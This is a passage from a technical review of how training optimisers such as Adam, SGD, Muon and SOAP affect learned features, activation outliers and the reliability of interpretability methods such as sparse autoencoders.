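| Digits above vehicles | the same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Bit strings | correlation with the complicated function | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Bit strings | correlation with the shortcut | 0.78 | 0.36 |

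The vehicle test separates the features a network contains from those it uses. The SGD network almost always failed on the worst group, but retraining its last layer raised accuracy to 71%. Its earlier layers must therefore have distinguished cars from trucks reasonably well, although its output made little use of that distinction. Much of the difference between trained networks could lie in how the last layer weighs the features.

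The bit-string test is the better evidence that the features differ. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both optimisers reached, so the difference isn't explained by SGD fitting the training data less well. However, the network was small and the data were artificial. Repeating the test with scalar-Adam, or with the input bits rotated, would show whether the result depends on the axes.

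### Equal speed without special axes

Muon's updates, like gradient descent's, do not depend on the choice of axes, so that choice cannot explain any difference between the features networks learn under the two optimisers. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that Muon lacks gradient descent's simplicity bias because networks trained with it learn all features at the same speed.

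Their theory starts with a two-layer linear network that has to learn several patterns of different strengths. As in Singh's factored models, gradient descent learns strong patterns first, and a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. Muon without momentum grows all patterns at the same speed and takes time proportional to √s, so a pattern a quarter as strong takes half as long to learn.

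A similar contrast appears in a simplified attention layer with several heads. Gradient descent learns one head at a time, whereas Muon without momentum learns all of them together. The proof assumes that each head starts aligned with one of the main directions of variation in the data, but the simulations show the same behaviour without this assumption.

To study spurious features, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, once with SGD and once with Muon. Each image also had one bright pixel whose position revealed the digit. They tested the networks on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the shape of the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

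SGD generalised better than Muon to images without the pixel when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. This fits the theory, in which gradient descent learns the stronger feature first. That helps if the stronger feature is the reliable one and hurts if it is the shortcut. The same reasoning could explain why SGD relied so heavily on the coloured patch in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment.

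The ranking uses each network's best accuracy during training, so it compares networks at different stages. The reversal may therefore depend on when networks learn the two features under each optimiser, as well as on where training ends.

### Shared rules and memorised cases

In another experiment, both optimisers fitted the training data perfectly. The network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, as a crude model of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each kind of input represented the numbers 1 to 4 by its own four vectors, and the network had to map each number to a fixed output vector. Every kind of input and output had its own linear layer, with one shared layer between the input and output layers.

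Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. The SGD network also answered the other 35 correctly, so it had learned a common representation of the four numbers. The network trained with momentum-free Muon answered only the 14 training combinations correctly. Both networks had converged, so slower learning cannot explain this failure.

The shared layer of the SGD network had a rank of about 4, the lowest that can represent the four numbers. The shared layer of the Muon network had a much higher effective rank. But Muon found the lowest-rank solution in Singh's matrix-sensing problem, so it does not always lead to higher rank.

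The gradients may explain the difference. A representation that serves many combinations receives a gradient from each of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a representation that serves only one. Muon removes this advantage by taking an equal step in every singular direction, so the random starting weights have more influence on which solution the network finds.

A small transformer trained with ordinary Muon failed in a similar way. It had two layers with two attention heads each, and it learned to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers. Counting in steps of three, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training data included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards and of 1 and 3 backwards, but not steps of 2 backwards. The SGD model did nearly as well on these missing steps as on steps of 2 forwards, while the Muon model did poorly on them. The SGD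 model also relied mainly on one head, whereas the Muon model used both more equally.

Presenting the data in a helpful order did not fix the problem, but making the weights learn in sequence helped. This supports the idea that Muon fails because it learns everything at once. The tasks are tiny, though, and each experiment takes only minutes on one GPU. Each task also has a single simple rule behind it, which favours an optimiser that finds simple solutions first.

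### Muon on natural images and text

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with larger models and natural data in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026). They trained the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer ViT-S to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text.

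To test robustness, the researchers added noise, blur and other defects to the images, and typing errors to the text. To test transfer, they trained a new classifier on top of each frozen image model, and fine-tuned the language models on instructions. They used Adam to fine-tune every language model, so only the original training differed. They left SGD out of the language comparisons because it trains these models poorly.

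| Model | Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | accuracy on corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S | accuracy on corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| ViT-S | accuracy at recognising car models | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | perplexity on text with typing errors | 39.7 | not tested | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, 354 million | perplexity on text with typing errors | 33.6 | not tested | 31.9 |
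| GPT-2, 124 million | perplexity after fine-tuning on Alpaca instructions | 16.3 | not tested | 15.1 |

Muon had the best average in each comparison, but some margins were small. On ResNet-18 it beat SGD by 0.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over three seeds. The result for the larger GPT-2 comes from a single run.

A more serious problem is that Ruan and colleagues gave every optimiser the same training budget, without matching the loss. Muon usually learns faster, so its models may have been better overall by the end of training. On text with typing errors, Muon's loss was 0.047 lower than Adam's for the smaller GPT-2 models, calculated from their perplexities. If it was also 0.047 lower on clean text, the errors raised the loss equally for both optimisers. The results tables do not list scores on clean text, so they do not show whether Muon's models were more robust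 to errors or just better trained overall.

Ruan and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the activations, averaged over layers. In the smaller GPT-2, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In ViT-S, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. They conclude that Muon learns more diverse features. In the larger GPT-2, however, the effective rank was only 5% higher with Muon than with Adam, at 29.7 against 28.3.

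Outliers could account for part of this gap. If one direction holds 90% of the total squared size of the activations and 99 others share the rest equally, the effective rank is only 2.2, but removing the large direction raises it to 99. For the language models, Ruan and colleagues stacked the activations of every token, which would include the first tokens, where Adam tends to produce very large values. For ViT-S, they used the average activation for each class of image. An effective rank below 2 across a thousand classes suggests that one component shared by all the classes dominates. Subtracting the mean and dropping the first tokens before computing the rank would give a better measure of diversity.

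Ruan and colleagues' theory does compare Adam and Muon at equal training loss. They analyse a linear classifier whose classes fall into groups (each breed of dog is a class, for example, and dogs are a group). One part of each input identifies the group and another identifies the class. If both parts are equally strong and each group has 100 classes, a classifier trained with Adam separates the groups 101 times as strongly as it separates the classes within a group. With Muon, the ratio is about 10. They proved that, with many groups and classes, Muon therefore gives a higher effective rank and a larger margin, which is the gap between the correct class and its closest rival.

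In this proof, every group and class has its own input coordinate. Rotating the inputs could change Adam's result but not Muon's. The theorem therefore compares the two optimisers for only one choice of axes, and the experiment by DePavia and colleagues shows that such a comparison may not hold for other choices.

### Why the findings on Muon differ

Both groups found that networks trained with Muon spread what they learn over more directions, but they disagree about whether this helps. In the routing task of Dragutinović and colleagues, four directions are enough, and any others only help the network memorise the training combinations. Photographs and web text, however, contain many weak but useful regularities, and learning these sooner could improve transfer. The two findings are compatible if extra directions help more when the data contains more useful structure.

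The comparisons also have different baselines. Dragutinović and colleagues mostly compared Muon with SGD, while Ruan and colleagues compared it only with Adam on language. Muon can be worse than SGD at finding a shared rule and still be better than Adam. For large language models, the comparison with Adam matters more in practice because SGD is hard to use at that scale.

A useful experiment would train some language models with Adam and others with Muon, all to the same loss, on natural text that has a few shared rules hidden in it and some combinations left out. This would test both claims on the same models.

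*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) compared optimisers at equal validation loss, using a transformer with 51 million parameters, but studied the path of the weights rather than the features. With AdamW, a single direction accounted for 78 to 81% of each layer's total squared displacement from its starting point. That share is unremarkable, because a random walk in many dimensions gives about 81% by the same calculation.

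The comparison with SGD is more informative. SGD's path stayed close to a straight line, whereas AdamW's spread over several directions. The optimisers therefore took different routes to the same loss, and did not differ only in speed. This does not show that the networks learned different features, since the weights can change without changing what the network computes.

### Selectivity, superposition and sparse autoencoders

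Neuron selectivity, or how much more strongly a neuron responds to one kind of input than to others, measures interpretability more directly than accuracy, margins or rank. Those three do not show whether one optimiser's features are easier to interpret than another's. The two-class problem studied by Vasudeva and colleagues is simple enough that selectivity can be calculated. With gradient descent, every neuron with a positive output weight responds equally to the centres of the two positive clusters. With sign updates, a neuron on the upper diagonal responds 2.5 times as strongly to the centre of the upper cluster as to that of the lower one, and a neuron on the lower diagonal does the reverse. On this problem, Adam's way of scaling gradients makes single neurons more informative.

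This result depends on the axes too. After the 5.6-degree turn, each of these neurons still responds about twice as strongly to one positive cluster as to the other, so the average selectivity hardly falls. But they all now favour the same cluster, so the network has many copies of one feature where it previously had two different features. A comparison of optimisers therefore has to measure both how selective each neuron is and how much the neurons differ from one another.

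Optimisers might also differ in how much superposition they cause. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share neurons or coordinates. Effective rank is a poor measure of superposition because it cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A layer with 50 dimensions can have an effective rank of 50 whether it stores 50 features or 500. A higher effective rank under Muon could mean more features, or the same features at more equal strengths.

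Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions, would give a better estimate. For a sound comparison, researchers would train the same architecture with Adam, SOAP and Muon to the same loss, using several seeds for each. They would then fit autoencoders of the same size to each model and compare reconstruction error at equal sparsity and the share of directions that people can interpret. Autoencoders can learn directions at any angle to the stored axes, so the models' neurons and residual coordinates would need a separate test. Comparing the stored axes with random rotations, as de Varda and colleagues did for released models, would show whether changing the optimiser affects the features themselves or only how closely they line up with the coordinates.

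## Whether Adam is a problem for interpretability

Anyone interpreting a network trained with Adam has to decide whether to correct for its special coordinates, ignore them or make use of them. Researchers have defended all three choices, and which one they defend depends largely on the methods they use. Some also conclude that an architecture's symmetries are a poor guide to what training will produce.

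### Comparing activations

The oldest concern is that a few large coordinates distort comparisons between activation vectors. Researchers often compare vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose two vectors of 1,000 entries both have 50 in the same position, and their other entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared entry adds 2,500 to the dot product, while the products of the other entries nearly cancel out. Each squared length is about 2,500 + 999 = 3,499, so the cosine similarity is about 2,500 / 3,499, or 0.71. The vectors look closely related, although they have only one entry in common.

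If the entry is 50 for every token, subtracting the average activation removes it, and the similarity falls to about 0. A random rotation, by contrast, spreads the 50 over all 1,000 coordinates, adding about 1.6 to a typical one. This reduces the kurtosis from about 510 to about 3, but the similarity stays at 0.71 because rotation preserves lengths and angles. High kurtosis and a dominant direction are therefore separate problems, and an optimiser can fix one without the other. In experiments by He and colleagues, for example, SOAP produced lower kurtosis than Adam but more similar token vectors.

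Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this kind of distortion in the transformers BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After they removed this coordinate, the similarities between random pairs of tokens explained only 3% of the variation in the original similarities. In GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 23% after they removed three coordinates.

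Because of this distortion, word similarities in the last layers of these models hardly matched human judgements, which misleadingly suggested to earlier researchers that the layers had lost general word meaning. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, similarities in the later layers matched human judgements about as well as those in the middle layers.

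They also found that the coordinates that dominate similarity have little influence on the model's predictions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. To measure influence, they set a coordinate's normalisation gain and offset to zero in one layer. Normalisation still divides by a vector length that includes the coordinate, so this test doesn't measure the coordinate's effect on the scale of the others. It does show that later computation barely uses the coordinate itself at that point.

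Subtracting the mean improved most layers but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary widely. Suppose the shared entry is 50 for half of the tokens and −50 for the rest. Its average is already zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, and the similarity of two tokens is about 0.71 or −0.71. Standardising fixes this by shrinking the coordinate to the scale of the others. In a randomly rotated stream, standardising would only reduce the similarity from 0.71 to about 0.5, because no single coordinate contains the whole large direction. Adam therefore makes large directions easier to find and remove by placing them on stored axes.

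### Large directions in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. An autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a longer, sparse list of feature strengths z, then reconstructs h from it:

z = g(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The function g sets negative entries to zero and often keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², so the directions with the most variance affect the loss most.

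Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models. A single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, which can make a poor reconstruction look nearly perfect. The autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

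The dominant direction also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for matching features in autoencoders trained from other random seeds. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who started with the top-ranked features would mostly be studying features that depend on the autoencoder's random seed.

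This happens because an autoencoder can reconstruct one large direction with different combinations of features. Suppose it has to reconstruct (50, 0). It can use a single feature along (1, 0) at strength 50, or two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) at strength 41.7 each, whose components outside the large direction cancel out. Removing one of the two leaves (25, −33.3) or (25, 33.3), so the reconstruction has a large error that is unrelated to what either feature represents. In four models, this loss of cancellation accounted for 88 to 100% of the damage from removing a top feature.

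The method of enforcing sparsity also affects which solution is favoured. Keeping the k largest strengths favours neither, but a penalty on the total strength favours the single feature, which needs a total of 50, over the pair, which needs 83.3. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 autoencoders, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

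Large averages can also prevent features from learning at all. An autoencoder feature is "dead" if it never activates. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports almost no dead features in GPT-2 but 72% in the protein model AlphaFold3, with the same training settings. If one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, an encoder weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10 to the feature's input for every token, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. Either shift outweighs the rest of the input, so the feature is always on with the positive weight and always off with the negative one.

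The ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ predicted the share of dead features at the start of training across 454 combinations of model and layer. Here μ is the mean activation and σ is the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation. In AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean reduced the share of dead features from 98% to under 5%. Dead features are a minor problem for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without them on every language model they tested.

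A rotation changes neither γ nor the variance along the first principal component. Both problems therefore come from the size of a direction, not its position on a stored axis. Adam may contribute to the size, as it did in Guo and colleagues' small task, but an optimiser that only keeps large directions off the stored axes wouldn't solve either problem. Fitting autoencoders to models trained with SOAP or OrthoAdam would test this.

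### Methods that look for directions

Many researchers treat the stored coordinates as unimportant because their methods look for directions at any angle. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption behind sparse autoencoders, which is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, while single coordinates respond to several unrelated things. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that interpretable features often lie off the axes and become visible only after dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

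Oskin goes further and describes the basis used by a transformer's middle layers as a "free gauge", an arbitrary choice that doesn't affect how well the model works. He inserted 13 different fixed rotations into the middle of his small transformer, and 25 training runs with them reached the same quality. This supports the claim that the model doesn't need any particular basis, but a method of interpretation could still depend on the basis the model happens to have.

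We can test whether each interpretability method depends on the choice of coordinates by rotating the activations from h to Qh, applying the method, and checking whether rotating its answer back gives the original result.

| Method | Same result after rotation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance | yes | rotation preserves lengths and angles |
| Principal components | yes | they rotate with the activations |
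| Steering vector from a difference of averages | yes | both averages rotate by Q |
| Linear probe with a penalty on squared weights | yes | the sum of squared weights stays the same |
| Linear probe with a penalty on absolute weights | no | the penalty favours weights on few coordinates |
| Rank correlation between two activation vectors | no | rotation changes the order of the entries |
| Any method that standardises each coordinate | no | the standard deviations depend on the axes |
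| Removing or editing single coordinates | no | the stored axes define the edit |

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour. One common kind is the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another. Rotating the model and the steering vector together does not change the vector's effect on behaviour.

For probes, the penalty on the weights determines whether the axes matter. The absolute values of the weights (1, 0) add up to 1, but after a 45-degree rotation the weights become about (0.71, 0.71), and the sum rises to about 1.41. The squares add up to 1 in both cases. Changing the axes can therefore change the direction a probe learns under a penalty on absolute weights, but not under a penalty on squared weights.

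Without a penalty on the weights, the direction a probe finds can depend on the optimiser used to train it. With 768 coordinates and 500 labelled examples, some set of weights will almost certainly classify every example correctly, even if the labels are random. As in the linear classifiers that Zhang, Zou and Cao studied, Adam then converges to a direction that depends on the stored axes, while gradient descent converges to one that does not. A small penalty on squared weights removes this difference if training runs to convergence.

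Lawson and colleagues standardise activation vectors before passing them to their autoencoder. Standardising can mean dividing a whole vector by one number, which treats all directions alike, or dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation, which changes the angles between directions. Two researchers who both report standardising their data may therefore be using methods with different symmetries.

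### Training sparse autoencoders with Adam

A sparse autoencoder's objective doesn't depend on the coordinates of the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training that combines the squared reconstruction error with a penalty or constraint on the feature strengths z. If we rotate the activations by Q, we can replace W_enc with W_enc Qᵀ, W_dec with QW_dec, and b with Qb. The encoder then computes W_enc Qᵀ(Qh − Qb) = W_enc(h − b), so every feature keeps the same strength. The reconstruction becomes Qĥ, and its distance from Qh equals the distance of ĥ from h. Every autoencoder for the original activations therefore has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones.

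Rotating the list of feature strengths, z, does affect the objective. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that such a rotation can leave the reconstruction unchanged while destroying the sparsity of z. An autoencoder therefore gives special status to the axes of z, which is how it identifies single features, but not to the axes of h.

Researchers usually train autoencoders with Adam, which depends on the axes in which activations are stored. Two autoencoders that start as rotated copies can therefore end up with different features, even though their objectives are equivalent. The gradient for a weight connecting coordinate i to a feature is proportional to the coordinate's value, hᵢ. If one coordinate has size 50 and another has size 1, a step of gradient descent changes the feature's input 2,500 times as much through the large coordinate as through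 the small one, because the large coordinate's weight moves 50 times as far and is then multiplied by a value 50 times as large. Adam's first step moves both weights equally far, so the ratio is only 50.

Adam thus partly compensates for large coordinates. A random rotation would remove this advantage by making all coordinates similar in size. This suggests that autoencoders might learn more easily in the stored axes of an Adam-trained model, at least when its large values vary too much for mean subtraction to remove them.

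The closest available measurement doesn't show such an advantage. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained autoencoders on the final activations of three language models with 360 to 600 million parameters. Each autoencoder used either the stored coordinates or coordinates along the singular directions of the unembedding matrix. The two sets differ only by an orthogonal transformation, so any difference in the results must come from training.

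Xiao and Wilson tested three text datasets and two levels of sparsity for each model, giving 18 settings with three seeds each. The unembedding's coordinates gave a better average reconstruction in all 18, but the share of variance explained differed by only 0.0002 to 0.0124. In six settings, at least one seed favoured the stored coordinates. They don't claim to have isolated Adam as the cause. Even so, the result is reassuring about reconstruction, because any effect of the axes was small.

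Rescaling the coordinates mattered much more. On one model and dataset, with eight active features, the autoencoder explained 64.0% of the variance in the unembedding's coordinates, 63.9% in the stored coordinates, and 47.7% after standardisation. The comparison somewhat disadvantages standardisation, because training minimised errors in the standardised scale, while the scores measure errors in the original scale. But the result suggests researchers should worry more about how they scale activations than about Adam's sensitivity to rotation.

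Autoencoders can reconstruct activations equally well without learning the same features. Delisle and Tan found many features that didn't recur between seeds, even though the autoencoders reconstructed the same activations. A better test would use Singh's twin design to train one autoencoder on the original activations and another on rotated ones, starting from equivalent weights, and then count the features that match. A third run with a tiny change to the starting weights would show how many features differ only because training amplifies small disturbances.

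### Using the stored axes

De Varda and colleagues argue that the stored coordinates are a source of information as well as a possible nuisance. If the axes were arbitrary, studying single coordinates would reveal no more than studying random directions. Because the axes carry some extra information, there is a reason to analyse single coordinates, and methods that ignore the axes miss that information.

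Representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare models with one another or with brains, can't detect rotations. It calculates the distance between every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances. Suppose two models have identical coordinates, and we randomly rotate one model's representation. The distances don't change, so the models still match perfectly, although their individual coordinates no longer correspond. To test whether two models have similar units, we therefore need a measure that depends on the axes.

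The effect is too small to make single coordinates a good substitute for learned directions. The average correlation between models is 0.27 for the stored axes and 0.25 for random ones. Squaring these gives about 7% and 6% of the variance, a difference of roughly one percentage point. De Varda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because the best rotation does much better, which they take as support for methods that study whole populations of units.

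A few coordinates could still be very informative even if the average advantage is small, but a search for them needs a suitable baseline. If 768 independent coordinates were all unrelated to a property, the best of them would still correlate with it at about 0.17 on 384 sentences by chance. De Varda and colleagues account for this by using held-out sentences and comparing the result with random rotations.

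Another basis may also be more useful than the stored one. Xiao and Wilson used single coordinates along the unembedding's singular directions to detect labels such as the emotion or topic of a text. The best of these coordinates outperformed the best autoencoder feature in all 18 settings, by up to 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the model were rotated, these axes would rotate with it, so their usefulness doesn't depend on Adam.

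The case for studying single units is stronger inside MLP layers, where the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special under any optimiser. According to de Varda and colleagues, Arora et al. (2026) found that circuits traced through MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. This supports studying individual neurons, but not individual residual coordinates.

### Arguments from architecture

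Elhage and colleagues found the special coordinates interesting because the architecture seemed to give no reason for them, since rotating the stream need not change the network's function. But training can still make some coordinates special, because it can treat networks that compute the same function differently.

This is a problem for arguments about gradient descent too. Suppose a model computes w = uv. It can represent w = 1 with u = 1, v = 1 or with u = 2, v = 0.5. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, one small step of gradient descent changes w by about −ηG(u² + v²). The factor u² + v² is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so w changes about twice as fast in the second case. Rotating the weight coordinates does not change the course of gradient descent, but this kind of rescaling does.

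Anyone who claims that training has no reason to favour some structure therefore has to consider the initial weights, the optimiser and any other operation used in training, such as dropout. The architectural argument is still useful as a baseline because it predicts a kurtosis near 3. Without this prediction, Elhage and colleagues could not have recognised the heavy tails as a puzzle. For interpretability, it makes sense to treat the architecture's symmetries as hypotheses about trained networks and test them by rotating the activations.

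### Remedies and their costs

Someone studying a released model can only change how they process its activations, while someone training a new model can also change the architecture or the optimiser. The table separates two problems a remedy might address: a direction so large that it dominates the results, and large values concentrated at stored coordinates.

| Remedy | Reduces a dominant direction? | Removes outliers at stored coordinates? | Main cost |
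|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | if it is nearly constant | if they are nearly constant | needs a representative sample |
| Leave out the first token | in some models | in some models | excludes that token from study |
| Mask or standardise coordinates | if it lies on a few axes | yes | discards or reweights information |
| Remove the top principal component | yes | if they lie along it | leaves that component unexplained |
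| Rotate after training | no | yes | discards information in the stored axes |
| Single-gain normalisation | not by itself | not by itself | requires training a new model |
| Train with gradient descent | probably | yes, in small models | many more training steps |
| Train with OrthoAdam or SOAP | not necessarily | mostly, in some architectures | extra computation and a new model |

Subtracting the mean takes little computation and is a sensible default before calculating cosine similarities. Lawson and colleagues do this when they compare the residual stream at neighbouring layers. Leaving out the first token is even simpler, but its effect depends on the model. Delisle and Tan found that it reduced the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

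For models like Qwen, Delisle and Tan recommend removing the top principal component before training the autoencoder, then adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

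Removing a large direction can also remove meaningful information, so the removed component deserves a separate analysis. Sun, Stolfo, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined autoencoder features that are active on a large share of tokens, which researchers often suspect are artefacts. Many of these features formed opposite pairs that reconstruct particular directions of the residual stream, and the features often reflected meaningful information in the model.

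Rotating a trained model barely changes its loss, but for interpretability, rotation is more useful as a control than as a remedy. Researchers can multiply the collected activations by a random orthogonal matrix without modifying the model. A finding about a direction should still hold after this rotation, while a finding about the stored coordinates should disappear.

Single-gain normalisation reduces performance little or not at all, but outliers persist if Adam is the optimiser, so it is mainly useful with a different one. Gradient descent needed about 8 to 16 times as many steps as Adam in the small models described earlier. OrthoAdam needs much less compute than gradient descent, but its benefit depends on the normalisation and softmax. When Muon is used, AdamW usually still trains the embeddings.

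SOAP needs extra memory. For a 768 × 3,072 weight matrix, storing both of its running averages in full takes about 10 million numbers, more than four times as many as the matrix contains. Any new optimiser may also change which features the network learns, so findings from a model trained to have ordinary coordinates may not apply to the Adam-trained models that people use.

None of these remedies removes superposition. If a layer of width 768 represents 10,000 features, at most 768 of them can have their own axis, and rotating the axes can't raise that limit. Sparse autoencoders address this by learning more directions than there are coordinates, but they have problems that a better basis doesn't solve. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, only 44 to 68% of all features recurred between training runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines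 were competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four common measures of quality.
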